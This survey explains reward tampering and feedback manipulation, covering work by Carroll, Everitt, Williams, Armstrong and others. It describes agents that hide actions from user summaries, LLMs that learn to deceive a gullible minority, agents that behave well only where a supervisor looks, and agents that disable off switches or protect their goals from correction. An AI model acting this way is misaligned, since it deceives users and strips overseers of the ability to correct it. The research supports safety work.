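If the assistant can change its user, the designer has to decide which version of the user it should try to satisfy. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. Some time later she tells it to forget that and order her a burger. She may have reconsidered, or the assistant may have spent months soothing her worries about her health because this made her easier to satisfy.

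Carroll and colleagues model such cases with a dynamic-reward MDP, which adds a variable θ for the user's cognitive state. This state includes the user's preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how they judge an outcome. The agent's action influences both the next θ and the next state of the world, and each θ has its own reward function R_θ. Someone must choose which θ's reward function to use for evaluating policies before any policy can count as the best.

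Another of their examples concerns Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories. Bob currently wants never to see them, even if he comes to believe in them. If he did become a believer, he would always want to see them. No policy is best by both his current preferences and those he would have as a believer. Suppose the system maximises the sum of Bob's ratings, each given by Bob as he is at the time. The first conspiracy theory lowers the sum by 100 points, but it converts Bob, and every later one raises it by 100. On any horizon longer than two steps, the system gets the highest total by converting him.

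Most people would object to that. But the same numbers could apply to someone who dreads running and comes to love it, and then the influence might seem welcome. So the mathematical structure alone may not be enough to identify the right answer. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find a weakness in each.

| Objective | Who judges the outcome | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
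| Real-time reward | The user at each moment | Rewards making the user easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The user at the end | Ignores every earlier objection to being changed |
| Initial reward | The user at the start | Can hold the user to preferences they would have outgrown |
| Natural shifts | The user as they would have become without the system | Gives up on helping the user improve beyond that |
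| Constrained real-time reward | The user at each moment, but the system may not alter how their preferences develop | May allow the system to do almost nothing |
| Myopic reward | The user now, about the next step only | Leaves influence that works within one step |
| Privileged reward | One chosen set of preferences | Somebody has to choose it |
| Unambiguous improvement | Every version of the user that could arise | Often allows only inaction |

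The weekly assistant has the first objective, since each Sunday's rating comes from the user as they are that Sunday. Scoring an assistant by the user's initial preferences seems to remove its reason to change the user, but it can still lead to harmful change. Suppose Derek wants above all to be a poet. An assistant scored this way will encourage him to become one. If living as a poet makes him hate being one, the assistant will keep encouraging him, because it is still scored by what he wanted at the start.

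The last objective in the table requires every version of the user to do at least as well, by their own standards, as they would if the system did nothing. No action by Bob's system meets this requirement, so it has to stay idle. Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers must either accept this degree of caution or make contestable judgements about which influence is acceptable. They assume that the designer already knows the user's preferences and how they change. A real system has to learn these, so it would face the same choice with less information.

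### Changing what the user believes

An agent can also affect later reports without changing what the user wants, by changing what they believe. Everitt and colleagues keep the intended reward function fixed in their diagrams. If the user's beliefs can change, the diagram gains another path:

agent's action → user's beliefs → user's correction → reward function → reward

Suppose a user tells the assistant to keep the monthly bills low, and the assistant cancels the home insurance. If the user found out, they would correct the instruction, and the assistant might then earn less reward. The assistant prevents this correction by leaving the cancellation out of its weekly summary, without touching the ratings file or the reward function. The user can correct the assistant at any time but sees no reason to.

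The path from the assistant's action through the user's beliefs is also there when the assistant tells the user something true and useful, so the diagram doesn't show whether an argument is honest or deceptive. A designer can't simply remove the path, because the user has to see the assistant's behaviour to judge it.

One possible remedy is to use each report to train a new agent instead of the one that produced the behaviour, so that an agent that misleads the user never receives the reward for it. But nobody can then correct an agent midway through its period, and the next agent still learns from a user who has been misled. If the designers also keep copying whichever agents scored best, they may bring the incentive back through selection, as in the experiments of Krueger and colleagues.

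Other people's agents may also have reasons to influence the user. Ward (2021) points out in *Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* that an agent acting for one person could manipulate a second person to change what that person's agent learns. For example, a shop's sales agent might persuade the user that delivery speed matters more than price, and the user's assistant would then learn to buy from that shop.

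### Language models trained on user ratings

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports the most direct experiments on this incentive. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, and another language model rated the conversations in the role of the user. The researchers then trained the first model towards the highly rated conversations and away from the badly rated ones. They repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

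The conversations began from 128,000 starting points in four kinds of situation. In the first, users described a problem such as a temptation to take drugs, and rated the chatbot well if it supported what they wanted to do. In the second, users asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool always failed and they couldn't see that it had. In the third, they asked whether to try something harmful for the first time. In the fourth, they asked political questions that revealed their own opinions.

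The original model behaved well in nearly all of these conversations, but within a few rounds of training it had learned harmful behaviour in all four situations. It encouraged drug use, claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, left out the risks of harmful choices and agreed with extreme political views. The same thing happened with Gemma 2, another family of models, at sizes up to 27 billion parameters.

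In the drug-use setting, Williams and colleagues then made only some of the users open to this kind of manipulation. Each user came with a short background, which for the vulnerable users hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when these users made up 2 percent of the total, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else ordinary advice. It learned to do this even when the background didn't mention gullibility. A designer who checked average behaviour would see very little wrong, and the model's scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language barely changed.

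The researchers tried mixing in ordinary safety training data, which had little effect even when it made up three quarters of the total. They also had a second language model remove harmful conversations from the training data, which worked better but not reliably. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the trained model from lying about the booking, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in that weather.

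These results concern the incentive within a period more than the one across periods, because the conversations had only one or two exchanges and the models had few later ratings to influence. The third situation comes closest to changing the user for later reports, because a user who took the harmful advice had a good experience at first and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. Williams and colleagues also tried horizons of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and they saw no significant increase in harm compared with one or two steps. They attribute this to a weak training method, so the experiment doesn't show how strong the incentive across periods would be with a better one.

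The users were also simulated. *PRISM-X* (2026) compared language models' conversations with real users to their conversations with users played by a model. Real users flattered less than the models they talked to, while simulated users flattered more and kept escalating their flattery as the conversation went on. A simulation may therefore overstate how easily a model can win approval. Williams and colleagues accept that their simulated feedback isn't representative of most users, but the 2 percent result means a small vulnerable minority would be enough.

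Training on real users' reactions has produced milder effects. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained a reward model to predict which chatbot messages users would mark with a heart. They combined its score with scores for helpfulness and safety, then compared three versions of the chatbot on live traffic, with at least a million prompts each.

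| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Only about one message in a thousand originally got a heart, so a 28 percent rise means 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. People tend to leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one, so the most heavily trained version began to say goodbye before the conversation was over, sometimes in several messages in a row. This is evidence that a model will exploit the timing of feedback. Han and colleagues didn't test whether the users themselves changed, so it isn't evidence that a model will reshape the people who give the feedback.

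Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of improving chatbots in use, describes a related effect with thumbs-up ratings. Users often skip the rating when the chatbot asks a clarifying question and give it after the final answer, so a reward model trained on these ratings scores a long answer higher than a question. The chatbots' developers judged such models unsuitable as a direct training target and used them only as one of several scores for ranking candidate responses. An agent that learns from such feedback can come to ask its user fewer questions, even if asking would have led to better work.

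## Changing what the agent optimises

A designer could try to prevent tampering by isolating or encrypting the reward function. Everitt and colleagues don't expect such defences to hold indefinitely, because a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most of them. They look instead for an objective under which the agent gains nothing by tampering, even when tampering is easy.

### Scoring the future with today's reward function

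Their first solution is current-reward optimisation, an idea they trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who in 2007 was designing programs that could rewrite any part of their own code. At time k, the agent goes through four steps:

1. It reads the reward function now in force, Θ_k.
2. For each policy it is considering, it predicts the future states of the world.
3. It scores every predicted state with Θ_k, whatever function will be in force when that state arrives.
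4. It takes the first action of the policy with the highest total. At the next time step it starts again, with whatever function it then finds.

A standard agent maximises the sum, over all later times t, of

R(S_t; Θ_t),

where S_t is the state of the world at time t and Θ_t is the reward function in force at that time. A current-reward agent maximises the sum of

R(S_t; Θ_k).

The two objectives differ only in the subscript on Θ. A standard agent can raise its total by changing Θ_t before time t. An agent that uses Θ_k can't do this, because Θ_k was already set when it chose its action at time k, and later reward functions don't appear in its sum.

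Suppose each diamond in the goal area currently earns +1 per step and each rock −1, and ten steps remain once the objects are in place. An agent that leaves the reward function alone and brings in one diamond earns 10. A standard agent that also flips the rock parameter to +1 and brings in a rock earns 20. A current-reward agent scores this outcome with the unflipped function, so the rock cancels out the diamond and the total is 0. It can still tamper, but it rates the result below bringing in the diamond alone.

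The agent must be able to run the reward function on imagined states, instead of just receiving rewards. This is simple when the function is a program. The weekly assistant gets its ratings from a person, so its designer would first have to train a model to predict the ratings.

In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt and colleagues compared the two kinds of agent in the earlier version of the gridworld, where the agent changes the rules by pushing words. The standard agent quickly learned to tamper and collected more observed reward. The current-reward agent didn't tamper, and did much better at collecting diamonds. It had no model of the world to plan with. It learned one value estimate for rocks in the goal area and another for diamonds there, and the current reward function determined which one it maximised. Learning separate estimates is easy with two kinds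 of object. The researchers expect that most agents that plan with a model would be fairly easy to convert to current-reward agents, and that agents without one may be harder.

### A goal that changes along the way

Because the agent rereads the reward function at every step, its goal changes whenever the function does. It might spend several steps pushing rocks into the goal area and then, after a correction, several more pushing them out to make room for diamonds. This is called time-inconsistency. How the agent deals with it depends on what it assumes about its own later actions.

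A TI-considering agent (TI stands for time-inconsistency) predicts that its later actions will serve whichever reward function is then in force. It works backwards from the last step, finding what it would do there under each possible function, then what it would do one step earlier, and so on. This gives it a reason to influence later reward functions after all. They don't enter its score directly, but they will steer its later actions, and those actions affect the states it is scoring now:

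A₁ → Θ₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₃

Here R₃ is the score that the reward function at time 1 gives to the state at time 3. On the rocks-and-diamonds board, the initial function wrongly rewards rocks. If the user corrected it, the agent's later actions would work against its present plan. The optimal TI-considering agent therefore walks around the user, keeps off the parameter tiles and gathers rocks. The detour adds two moves. Stephen Omohundro had argued in 2008 that agents would want to preserve their reward functions because a change would turn their later actions against their present goals.

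A TI-ignoring agent plans as if it will optimise its current reward function at every later step, even though it will switch as soon as the function changes. Later reward functions therefore don't affect its predicted score, even by changing how it acts, so it has no incentive to protect or alter the function. On this board, the shortest path to the rocks crosses the user tile. The agent steps on the tile on its way to the rocks, receives the correction and gathers diamonds from then on.

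| Agent | Scores future states with | Expects its later actions to serve | What it does on the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | The function in force at each step | The function in force at each step | Makes rocks and diamonds both worth +1 and gathers both |
| TI-considering | Today's function | The function in force at each step | Avoids the user and gathers rocks |
| TI-ignoring | Today's function | Today's function | Walks over the user and gathers diamonds |

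The good result in the last row depends partly on the layout. A TI-ignoring agent neither avoids the user nor seeks the user out. If the user stood one cell to the left, the agent would walk past and gather rocks, since it has no reason to ask whether rocks are really the goal. It would also walk over a parameter tile on its shortest route, accidentally flipping its own goal. Everitt and colleagues therefore say that the choice between the two agents depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it.

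### What the two results assume

The results depend on assumptions about the reward function. It is private if it affects the world only through the agent's actions. It is uninformative if it reveals nothing about how the world will develop. It is state-based if the score for any moment depends only on the state of the world at that moment, not on which reward function is then in force.

If all three conditions hold, the only instrumental goal a TI-considering agent may have for the reward function is to preserve it. A TI-ignoring agent has no instrumental goal to influence the function, and this requires only that the function be private and state-based.

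An agent's reward function is not private if others can inspect it and react to it. Everitt and colleagues mention an agent that changes its reward function to convince others that it will cooperate. Similarly, a shop might offer its lowest prices only to assistants whose reward function favours buying there. An assistant that currently values low prices would then have a reason to adopt such a function.

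The reward function is informative if the user's corrections reveal something about the world. Suppose the user knows that a rail strike is coming and would adjust the assistant's travel settings for it. A TI-considering assistant that would benefit from knowing about strikes could set them wrongly and see how the user corrects them. A TI-ignoring agent avoids this problem if it plans as though it will never see the later reward functions.

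A reward function is no longer state-based if, for example, a company scores its assistant partly on the average of the assistant's future scores. Those scores depend on later reward functions, so the current function assigns more reward to a future in which its replacement gives higher scores, and the assistant again has an incentive to tamper.

Everitt and colleagues accept that in many settings the assumptions won't fully hold, and that designers will have to judge case by case how much this matters. The guarantee also covers only the reward function. A TI-ignoring assistant has no reason to hide the cancelled home insurance to avoid a correction, because the correction would work by changing the reward function. But if the current reward function rewards the user's contentment, the assistant may still raise it by changing the user, because contentment is part of the state of the world.

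Judging the future by today's function can also hold users to preferences they would have outgrown, which Carroll and colleagues call reward lock-in.

### Learning rules that ignore interruptions

The idea of a TI-ignoring agent comes from work on interruptions. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong describe a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the times the robot goes out, and a person then has to shut it down and carry it back in. The robot loses reward when this happens, so it learns to stay indoors, although nobody meant to discourage it from going out. In the same way, an agent could learn to disable its off switch.

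Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's behaviour instead of an event in the world. When someone presses a button, another policy, such as stopping all movement, takes over. An agent is safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, its own policy becomes as good as the best policy for a world where nobody will ever interrupt it again. An agent that always stops at the same place never learns what lies beyond it, so the chance that a press takes effect has to start below 1 and rise towards it slowly enough for the agent to keep exploring.

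Whether a learner has this property can depend on one detail of its update rule. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard methods that keep a table of estimates Q(s, a), each the total reward to expect after action a in state s. After a step that brings reward r and leads to state s′, they move the estimate towards

Q-learning: r + γ × (the highest Q(s′, a′) for any action a′)

Sarsa: r + γ × Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action that actually came next.

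If a person stops the agent in the next state, s′, the interruption affects Sarsa's value estimate but not Q-learning's. In an example from Orseau and Armstrong, the agent has two options. The first earns 1 per step but passes through a place where an interruption can make the agent lose a step's reward. The second earns 0.9 per step with no interruptions. At a discount factor of 0.5, the first is worth 2 without interruptions and the second 1.8. Interruptions that take effect at least half the time reduce the first option's value to below 1.75. Q-learning still learns to prefer the first option, while Sarsa learns to avoid the interruptions permanently. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if it updates with the action its own policy would have chosen. Orseau and Armstrong also prove that a modified version of an ideal agent, one that can learn any deterministic computable environment, is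 safely interruptible in a slightly weaker sense.

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extends the analysis to every case where the executed action may differ from the one the policy chose, whether because of a human override, a safety filter or a damaged motor. Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning, if it keeps trying every action in every state, converges to the behaviour that would be best if nothing modified its actions. So does the corrected Sarsa, which they call virtual Sarsa. Ordinary or "empirical" Sarsa accounts for modifications to later actions but not to the current one. Evolution strategies, which try many variants of a policy and favour those that collect the most reward, account for all modifications.

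They tested this with an agent that can do a task in a simulation or in reality. Completing the task earns a reward of 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting a bug earns 1 in the simulation and 3 in reality. If the agent enters the real task, a supervisor first runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the bug there, the supervisor makes the agent abort, with a penalty of 3. They reverse one in ten of the agent's choices between simulation and reality to ensure that it explores.

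| Learning method | Chooses | In the simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit, but has to abort | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit, but has to abort | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes the task | Exploits | 2.7 |

All 100 training runs gave the same policies. An agent that chose reality and always completed the task honestly would average 1.8. Evolution strategies beat this by behaving well only where the supervisor was looking. Q-learning did worst, but Langlois and Everitt argue that it is among the better options here, because its open attempts to exploit the bug show the supervisor that the reward function is flawed.

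Methods that ignore modifications to the agent's actions ignore harmful modifications too. In a gridworld with an off switch, Q-learning and virtual Sarsa, which ignore such modifications, left the switch alone, while empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies disabled it. In another gridworld, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, after which random moves replaced 90 percent of its actions. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa drank the whisky, and the other two avoided it. Designers can sometimes get an agent to leave the switch alone and avoid the whisky by recording the switch's effect as a change in the action and the whisky's effect as a change in the world.

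Leike and colleagues, who built the original versions of these gridworlds, had suggested that the dividing line was between methods that learn about the policy they are following, like Sarsa, and methods that can learn about a different policy, like Q-learning. Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample, because it learns about its own policy but still behaves like Q-learning. Policy-gradient methods, which Turner's argument about reward is about, remain less well understood. Langlois and Everitt tried an early one, REINFORCE, on a small test and found that it behaved unlike any of the other methods. They left its behaviour for later work, and Orseau and Armstrong didn't know whether all policy-search methods could easily be made safely interruptible.

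None of these learning rules prevents reward tampering by itself. Q-learning may ignore changes to its actions, but it still learns from the observed reward, so in the rocks-and-diamonds world it would learn to flip the parameters. To prevent this, it has to be combined with scoring by the current reward function.

### Indifference

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, change the rewards instead of the learning rule. Their example is a robot at a concert that gives wristbands to adults at the door and later serves drinks at the bar. At the door, it loses a point each time it asks for ID. A human checks 1 percent of the guests whose ID it didn't ask for, and the robot loses a point for each mistake found. At the bar, it earns a point for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband. Half the guests are adults and half are underage, and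 two-thirds of each group look it. The robot gives everyone a wristband because this earns it 0.99 points per guest, compared with about 0.5 if it honestly goes by looks.

One remedy is to have the robot maximise only its door reward, R, until the bar opens, and only its bar reward, R′, after that. When the switch comes, the robot receives a single corrective payment:

C = (the most it could still have earned under R) − (what it now expects to earn under R′)

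The reward the agent goes on to earn under R′ cancels the last term, so its expected total is what it could have earned without the switch. The robot then gains nothing from extra wristbands, because each point they would bring at the bar reduces the compensating reward by a point. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that such an agent acts optimally for R before the switch and optimally for R′ after it. If a user replaced an assistant's reward function in the same way, the assistant would have no reason to resist the change or to bring it about.

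Another remedy is to base the robot's rewards only on guests whose ID a person checks. The robot can't influence who gets checked, so it behaves as if a person checked everybody and gives wristbands only to guests it believes are adults.

Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that an agent has no reason to keep the corrective payment mechanism, because deleting it would neither raise nor lower the agent's expected reward. They suggest cancelling slightly less than all of the later reward, which should make the mechanism more stable. They also distinguish indifference from corrigibility, in which an agent actively helps people guide it towards better rewards. An indifferent assistant will let its user correct it, but it won't mention that it needs correcting.

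### Current-reward optimisation in larger systems

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) builds the idea into standard methods that train neural networks on stored experiences, each consisting of a state, an action, the reward and the next state. When the reward in a new experience differs from what the agent's reward model predicts, the method briefly trains two copies of the agent, one with the new experience and one without it. It scores both copies' behaviour using the agent's current estimates, and keeps the experience only if including it doesn't lower the score.

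In the researchers' version of the rocks-and-diamonds world, a switch makes rocks earn +10 in observed reward. Learning from this reward would lead the agent to push rocks into the goal area, but its current estimates still count each rock as −1, so the method discards the experience. The researchers tested the method in four gridworlds and on three simulated robots, including an arm that could earn 50 points by keeping its tip in one small region for 15 frames. Ordinary learners exploited the flaws in the observed reward, while agents using the method did about as well as agents trained on the true reward.

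The method needs some initial experience free of tampering. For the gridworlds, the researchers collected it in a safe version without the switch or its equivalent. For the robots, random movements were enough, because they rarely triggered the flaw. If the agent's estimate of a policy's true performance is never wrong by more than ε, the method provably rejects any experience that would lower performance by more than 2ε, though nothing guarantees that ε is small.

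The same test could reject a genuine correction. If the agent's initial experience had taught it that rocks were good, learning from a corrected reward would lead to behaviour that scores badly under its current estimates, so the method would discard the correction. Like a TI-considering agent, it would then protect its current values whether or not they were right.

In one of the gridworlds, the agent waters tomatoes, and stepping on a bucket makes every cell look like a watered tomato. The reward function itself was fine but received false input, so for this test Opryshko and colleagues also had to supply a model of the world that the bucket didn't distort.

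### Delusion boxes and fake diamonds

Current-reward optimisation doesn't remove the incentive for an agent to tamper with its inputs, because this tampering leaves the reward function unchanged. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau described the extreme case, the delusion box, in 2011. The agent builds a box around itself and its reward function and controls all the inputs to both. Everitt and colleagues compare this to people using virtual reality to make their circumstances seem more interesting than they are.

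In the camera gridworld, the fake diamonds taped to the lens move with the agent, and they all come off if it tries to add a fifth. The reward function receives only the latest view, in which fake and real diamonds look the same.

A history-based reward function instead receives the whole record of actions and observations, which shows whether the diamonds appeared after the agent visited the tile that adds fakes. Everitt and colleagues show that if some deterministic policy (a fixed rule from histories to actions) reliably does the task, then some history-based reward function solves the problem. That function gives reward only as long as the agent has followed the policy. On this board, it would reward taking one step up, one step to the right and then standing still.

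This proves that a suitable function exists, but a designer who could write down the right policy could program it directly instead of using a learning agent. A useful function would have to detect from the record that the task was complete, however the agent completed it. That is difficult when the agent can affect how its observations relate to the facts. History-based rewards also can't stop an agent from replacing the reward function, since the old function can't penalise anything after it has been replaced.

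Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012 to base the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of on its raw observations. An agent that plans with a model keeps a belief state, which summarises the parts of its history that help it predict what it will observe next. After taping a fake diamond to the camera, the agent can predict well only if it keeps track of which diamonds are fake, because the fakes move with the camera while the real ones stay put. Adding another fake changes the view, but the agent still needs to record where the real diamonds are in its belief state. A reward function that takes the belief state as input can therefore exclude the fakes.

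But a belief state is a set of numbers whose meaning depends on the model that produced them. One model might represent 90 percent confidence that the world is in state 1 rather than state 2 as (0.9, 0.1). After further training, or tampering, it might represent the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function based on the first number would then encourage the opposite behaviour, although nothing in the world had changed.

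This is another case of time-inconsistency (TI), and the same two responses are possible. A TI-considering agent may have an instrumental goal to preserve its model, which could hinder improvements to it. A TI-ignoring agent has no instrumental goal to influence the model, provided the reward function is fixed and the model is private.

Even with a TI-ignoring agent, belief-based rewards solve the problem only if the reward function can correctly compute from the belief state whether the task is complete. In a neural network, the belief state may be a long list of unlabelled numbers. If the reward function decodes some of them incorrectly, the agent can score highly by getting into belief states that are wrongly counted as success. Everitt and colleagues note that if an agent does not alter its model, the relationship between states of the world and belief states remains stable, so the beliefs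 are interpretable at least in principle. They leave open whether training can encourage agents to have transparent beliefs.

The agent's beliefs also have to cover the task's outcome. Training a model to predict observations encourages it to represent only what affects them. The weekly assistant's model would learn to track whether the home insurance was still in force, because later letters depend on it, but not whether a recipient liked a present the assistant had chosen, if nothing the assistant might observe would ever reveal this. A reward function can help by rewarding the agent only once the evidence is clear, which gives the agent a reason to look for it.

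A belief state can't contain more information than the history it summarises, so a history-based function could in principle handle any task that a belief-based one can. But the belief state is shorter and contains what the agent uses to plan.

Everitt and colleagues combine belief-based rewards with TI-ignoring current-reward optimisation. Under their assumptions, the resulting agent has no instrumental goal to tamper with its reward function or its inputs. They add that the problem of specifying a good reward function remains open. In the rocks-and-diamonds world, the TI-ignoring agent gathers diamonds only because the user tile already holds the right values. Somebody has to supply those values, either by writing them down or by having the agent learn them from the user.

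## Asking the user what the goal is

An agent can learn its goal by asking the user and adopting the answer. Often, people's answers are first used to train a reward function, which then stays fixed while the agent maximises it. But a deployed agent may have to learn its goal and pursue it at the same time. The user's answer then affects how much reward the agent can expect, which gives the agent a reason to prefer one answer to another.

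Suppose the weekly assistant has to ask whether its user wants a cheap holiday or a restful one, and cheap holidays are much easier to arrange well. The assistant will score higher if the user chooses "cheap", so it could gain by asking on the day the credit card bill arrives. It would still have asked first, as its designers intended, and followed the answer.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) identifies which ways of learning a goal allow this kind of manipulation.

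### Riggable, unriggable and uninfluenceable learning

In their model, a complete history h is the full sequence of the agent's actions and observations. A learning process ρ assigns each complete history a probability for every possible reward function R. The agent's score for a history is

Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) × R(h),

the average of the rewards that the candidate functions give, weighted by their probabilities. The agent can raise this score by doing well according to a likely reward function, or by making a function that pays more become the likely one.

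The running example is a child who chooses a career by asking one parent. The parent answers "banker" or "doctor", and that answer is final. Doing well is easier for a banker, so the banker reward function gives 10 and the doctor reward function gives 1. The child always learns from the answer by the same rule, but the rule's properties depend on what the child believes about the parents.

| What the child believes | Expected reward from asking the mother | Expected reward from asking the father | Type of process |
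|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 5.5 | 5.5 | Uninfluenceable |
| All four pairs of answers are equally likely | 5.5 | 5.5 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 10 | 1 | Riggable |

A learning process is riggable if the agent's behaviour can change the average reward function it expects to end up with. The process in the last row is riggable because the child chooses a career by choosing whom to ask, and so learns nothing from the answer. In an unriggable process, the expected average reward function is the same for every policy, from every point in the history.

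An uninfluenceable process meets a stronger condition, that the goal depends only on facts about the environment. Formally, there must be a rule η that assigns reward functions to each possible environment μ, such that

P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) × P(μ | h).

The last factor is the probability of each environment given the history, so the agent learns its goal by working out which environment it is in. In the first row of the table, the parents have already agreed, and asking either of them reveals what they agreed on.

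The second row has no such rule. In one environment, the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". If the child asks the mother and hears "banker", it becomes certain that it should be a banker while this environment is still possible, so η must assign banking to this environment. If the child asks the father and hears "doctor", the same reasoning requires η to assign medicine to the same environment, and no rule can do both.

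The balance in the second row is also fragile. The child could find the mother's diary and learn that she will say "banker". This true information would make the process riggable, because asking her would be worth 10 and asking the father would still be worth 5.5.

In *Learning and manipulating learning*, an introduction to the paper, Armstrong connects unriggability to the basic rule that someone about to look at evidence can't expect it to move their belief in a particular direction. Suppose an agent's goal depends on whether a covered coin shows heads. Looking at the coin will make the agent certain, but beforehand it expects each goal with probability one half. Setting the coin to heads also makes the agent certain, but then it knows the result in advance. In both cases the agent follows the same rule of going by what the coin shows.

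More careful rules can fail too. Armstrong imagines an AI that has to find out whether people prefer cake or death by asking two guards, one of whom always lies. Once it is 99 percent sure which guard tells the truth, it must adopt that guard's answer. Suppose it is 98 percent sure that the red guard is truthful, the red guard will probably say "cake", and the AI could score much higher by providing death. It then gains by not investigating further. If it is powerful enough, it can also take control of the red guard, force the answer "death" and only then become 99 percent sure.

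### Rewarding the agent for asking

A designer could try to prevent this by making asking worth more than acting without asking. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, gave a counterexample in the discussion of another essay by Armstrong, *Why we want unbiased learning processes*, in which an agent can either ask a person whether they want to try heroin or give them the drug without asking. The designer has made asking worth 2 points more than not asking under every goal the agent might learn.

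| Goal the agent ends up with | Reward for giving the drug | Reward for asking |
|---|---|---|
| The person likes the drug (learned by giving it) | **5** | 7 |
| The person doesn't want it (learned by asking) | −1 | **1** |

If the agent gives the person heroin, it sees their ecstasy, adopts the first goal and receives 5. If it asks first, the person refuses, and the agent adopts the second goal and receives 1. So it gives the drug without asking. The designer set the bonus by comparing the two actions under the same goal, but each action leads to a different goal, so the agent compares 5 with 1.

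A bonus of more than 6 would be enough here, because the drug is worth 6 points more under the first goal than under the second. But the designer would have to know in advance how much the agent could gain by changing its goal, and a bonus that large might also encourage the agent to ask pointless questions.

*Why we want unbiased learning processes* contains a simpler version. An agent chooses between two actions, and its choice also determines which of two reward functions is correct.

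| | First action | Second action |
|---|---|---|
| First reward function | **2** | 3 |
| Second reward function | 0 | **1** |

The second action is better by a point under both functions. But the first action makes the first function correct, so the agent takes it and gets 2 instead of 1. Similarly, the child in the riggable case still asks the mother even if doing so lowers the reward by a point under both careers, because the child gets 9 instead of 1.

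Armstrong and colleagues prove that a learning process is riggable if and only if its reward functions can be relabelled so that the agent's best policy is certain to do worse than some other policy by every reward function the agent might learn. An agent with an unriggable process never chooses such a policy.

The certainty matters in that result, because a good policy can have a lower expected reward than doing nothing under every candidate reward function. Suppose two reward functions are equally likely to be correct, and the agent finds out which one is correct and then maximises it. This earns 1 by the correct function and −2 by the other, so the policy's expected reward is −0.5 under each function, while doing nothing earns 0. Finding out is still the right choice, because the −2 always comes from the incorrect function.

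Shah suggested that the agent should choose each action using its current estimate of the goal and update the estimate only afterwards. If it thinks the two goals in the heroin example are equally likely, it values giving the drug at 2 and asking at 4, so it asks. Armstrong replied, correctly, that the current estimate also depends on the agent's past actions, but this agent didn't take those actions in order to change the estimate. Like the TI-ignoring agent, which plans as if its goal will never change, it has no reason to steer what it learns. Shah argued that such an agent might be safe even with a riggable process.

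The drawback is that an agent that ignores how an answer would change its goal gains nothing from hearing the answer, so it has no reason to learn either. In Shah's example, it asks only because the designer rewards it for asking. Everitt and colleagues warn programmers that they can build such an agent by mistake. If the program makes a best guess at the goal from the data so far and scores all predicted futures by that guess, the agent is TI-ignoring and does not plan to learn.

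Rewarding the right answer can also go wrong. Armstrong and colleagues mention an algorithm that is supposed to ask users for a secret password and indirectly gets a reward when they type it correctly. The algorithm therefore has an incentive to tell them the password. A correct entry would normally be evidence that the user already knew the password, but it no longer is once the algorithm has told them.

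Researchers who train language models to ask clarifying questions face related problems. *InfoPO* (2026) considers a reward for how much a user's reply changes what the model will do next. A model could exploit this by asking "Could you tell me more?", which may produce a long reply and a large change without supplying the missing facts. The paper calls this open-question reward hacking. *Asking What Matters* (2026), which trains models to clarify software tasks, penalises questions that the task description already answers and questions that would suit almost any task. It also scores questions by whether the full description contains an answer. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) measures how much a reply helps a frozen reference model predict the correct final answer, so the measure doesn't change as the trained model does.

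In the last two methods, the full description or the correct answer exists before the model asks anything, so its questions cannot change the goal. A deployed model can rely only on the user, whose answer may depend on how and when the model asks.

### Manipulating an unriggable process

An agent that can't change its expected goal may still be able to manipulate the process that determines its goal. Armstrong and colleagues give the example of an agent about to play chess, whose side and goal are decided by a coin toss. On heads, it plays white and gets a reward of 1 if white wins. On tails, it plays black and gets a reward of 1 if white doesn't win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two goals, but not the sides.

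Each goal has a probability of one half whether or not the agent swaps them, so the process is unriggable. But after a swap, the agent always gets its reward for losing, and losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning. Against an equal opponent, ignoring draws, it would get about 0.5 per game by playing honestly and nearly 1 by swapping.

A comment on Armstrong's essay *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* suggests an analogy with measuring the effect of a treatment. An unriggable process seems to require that the agent's actions have no average effect on the goal, while an uninfluenceable process seems to require that they have no effect in any individual case. The swap changes the goal in every game, but the changes cancel out.

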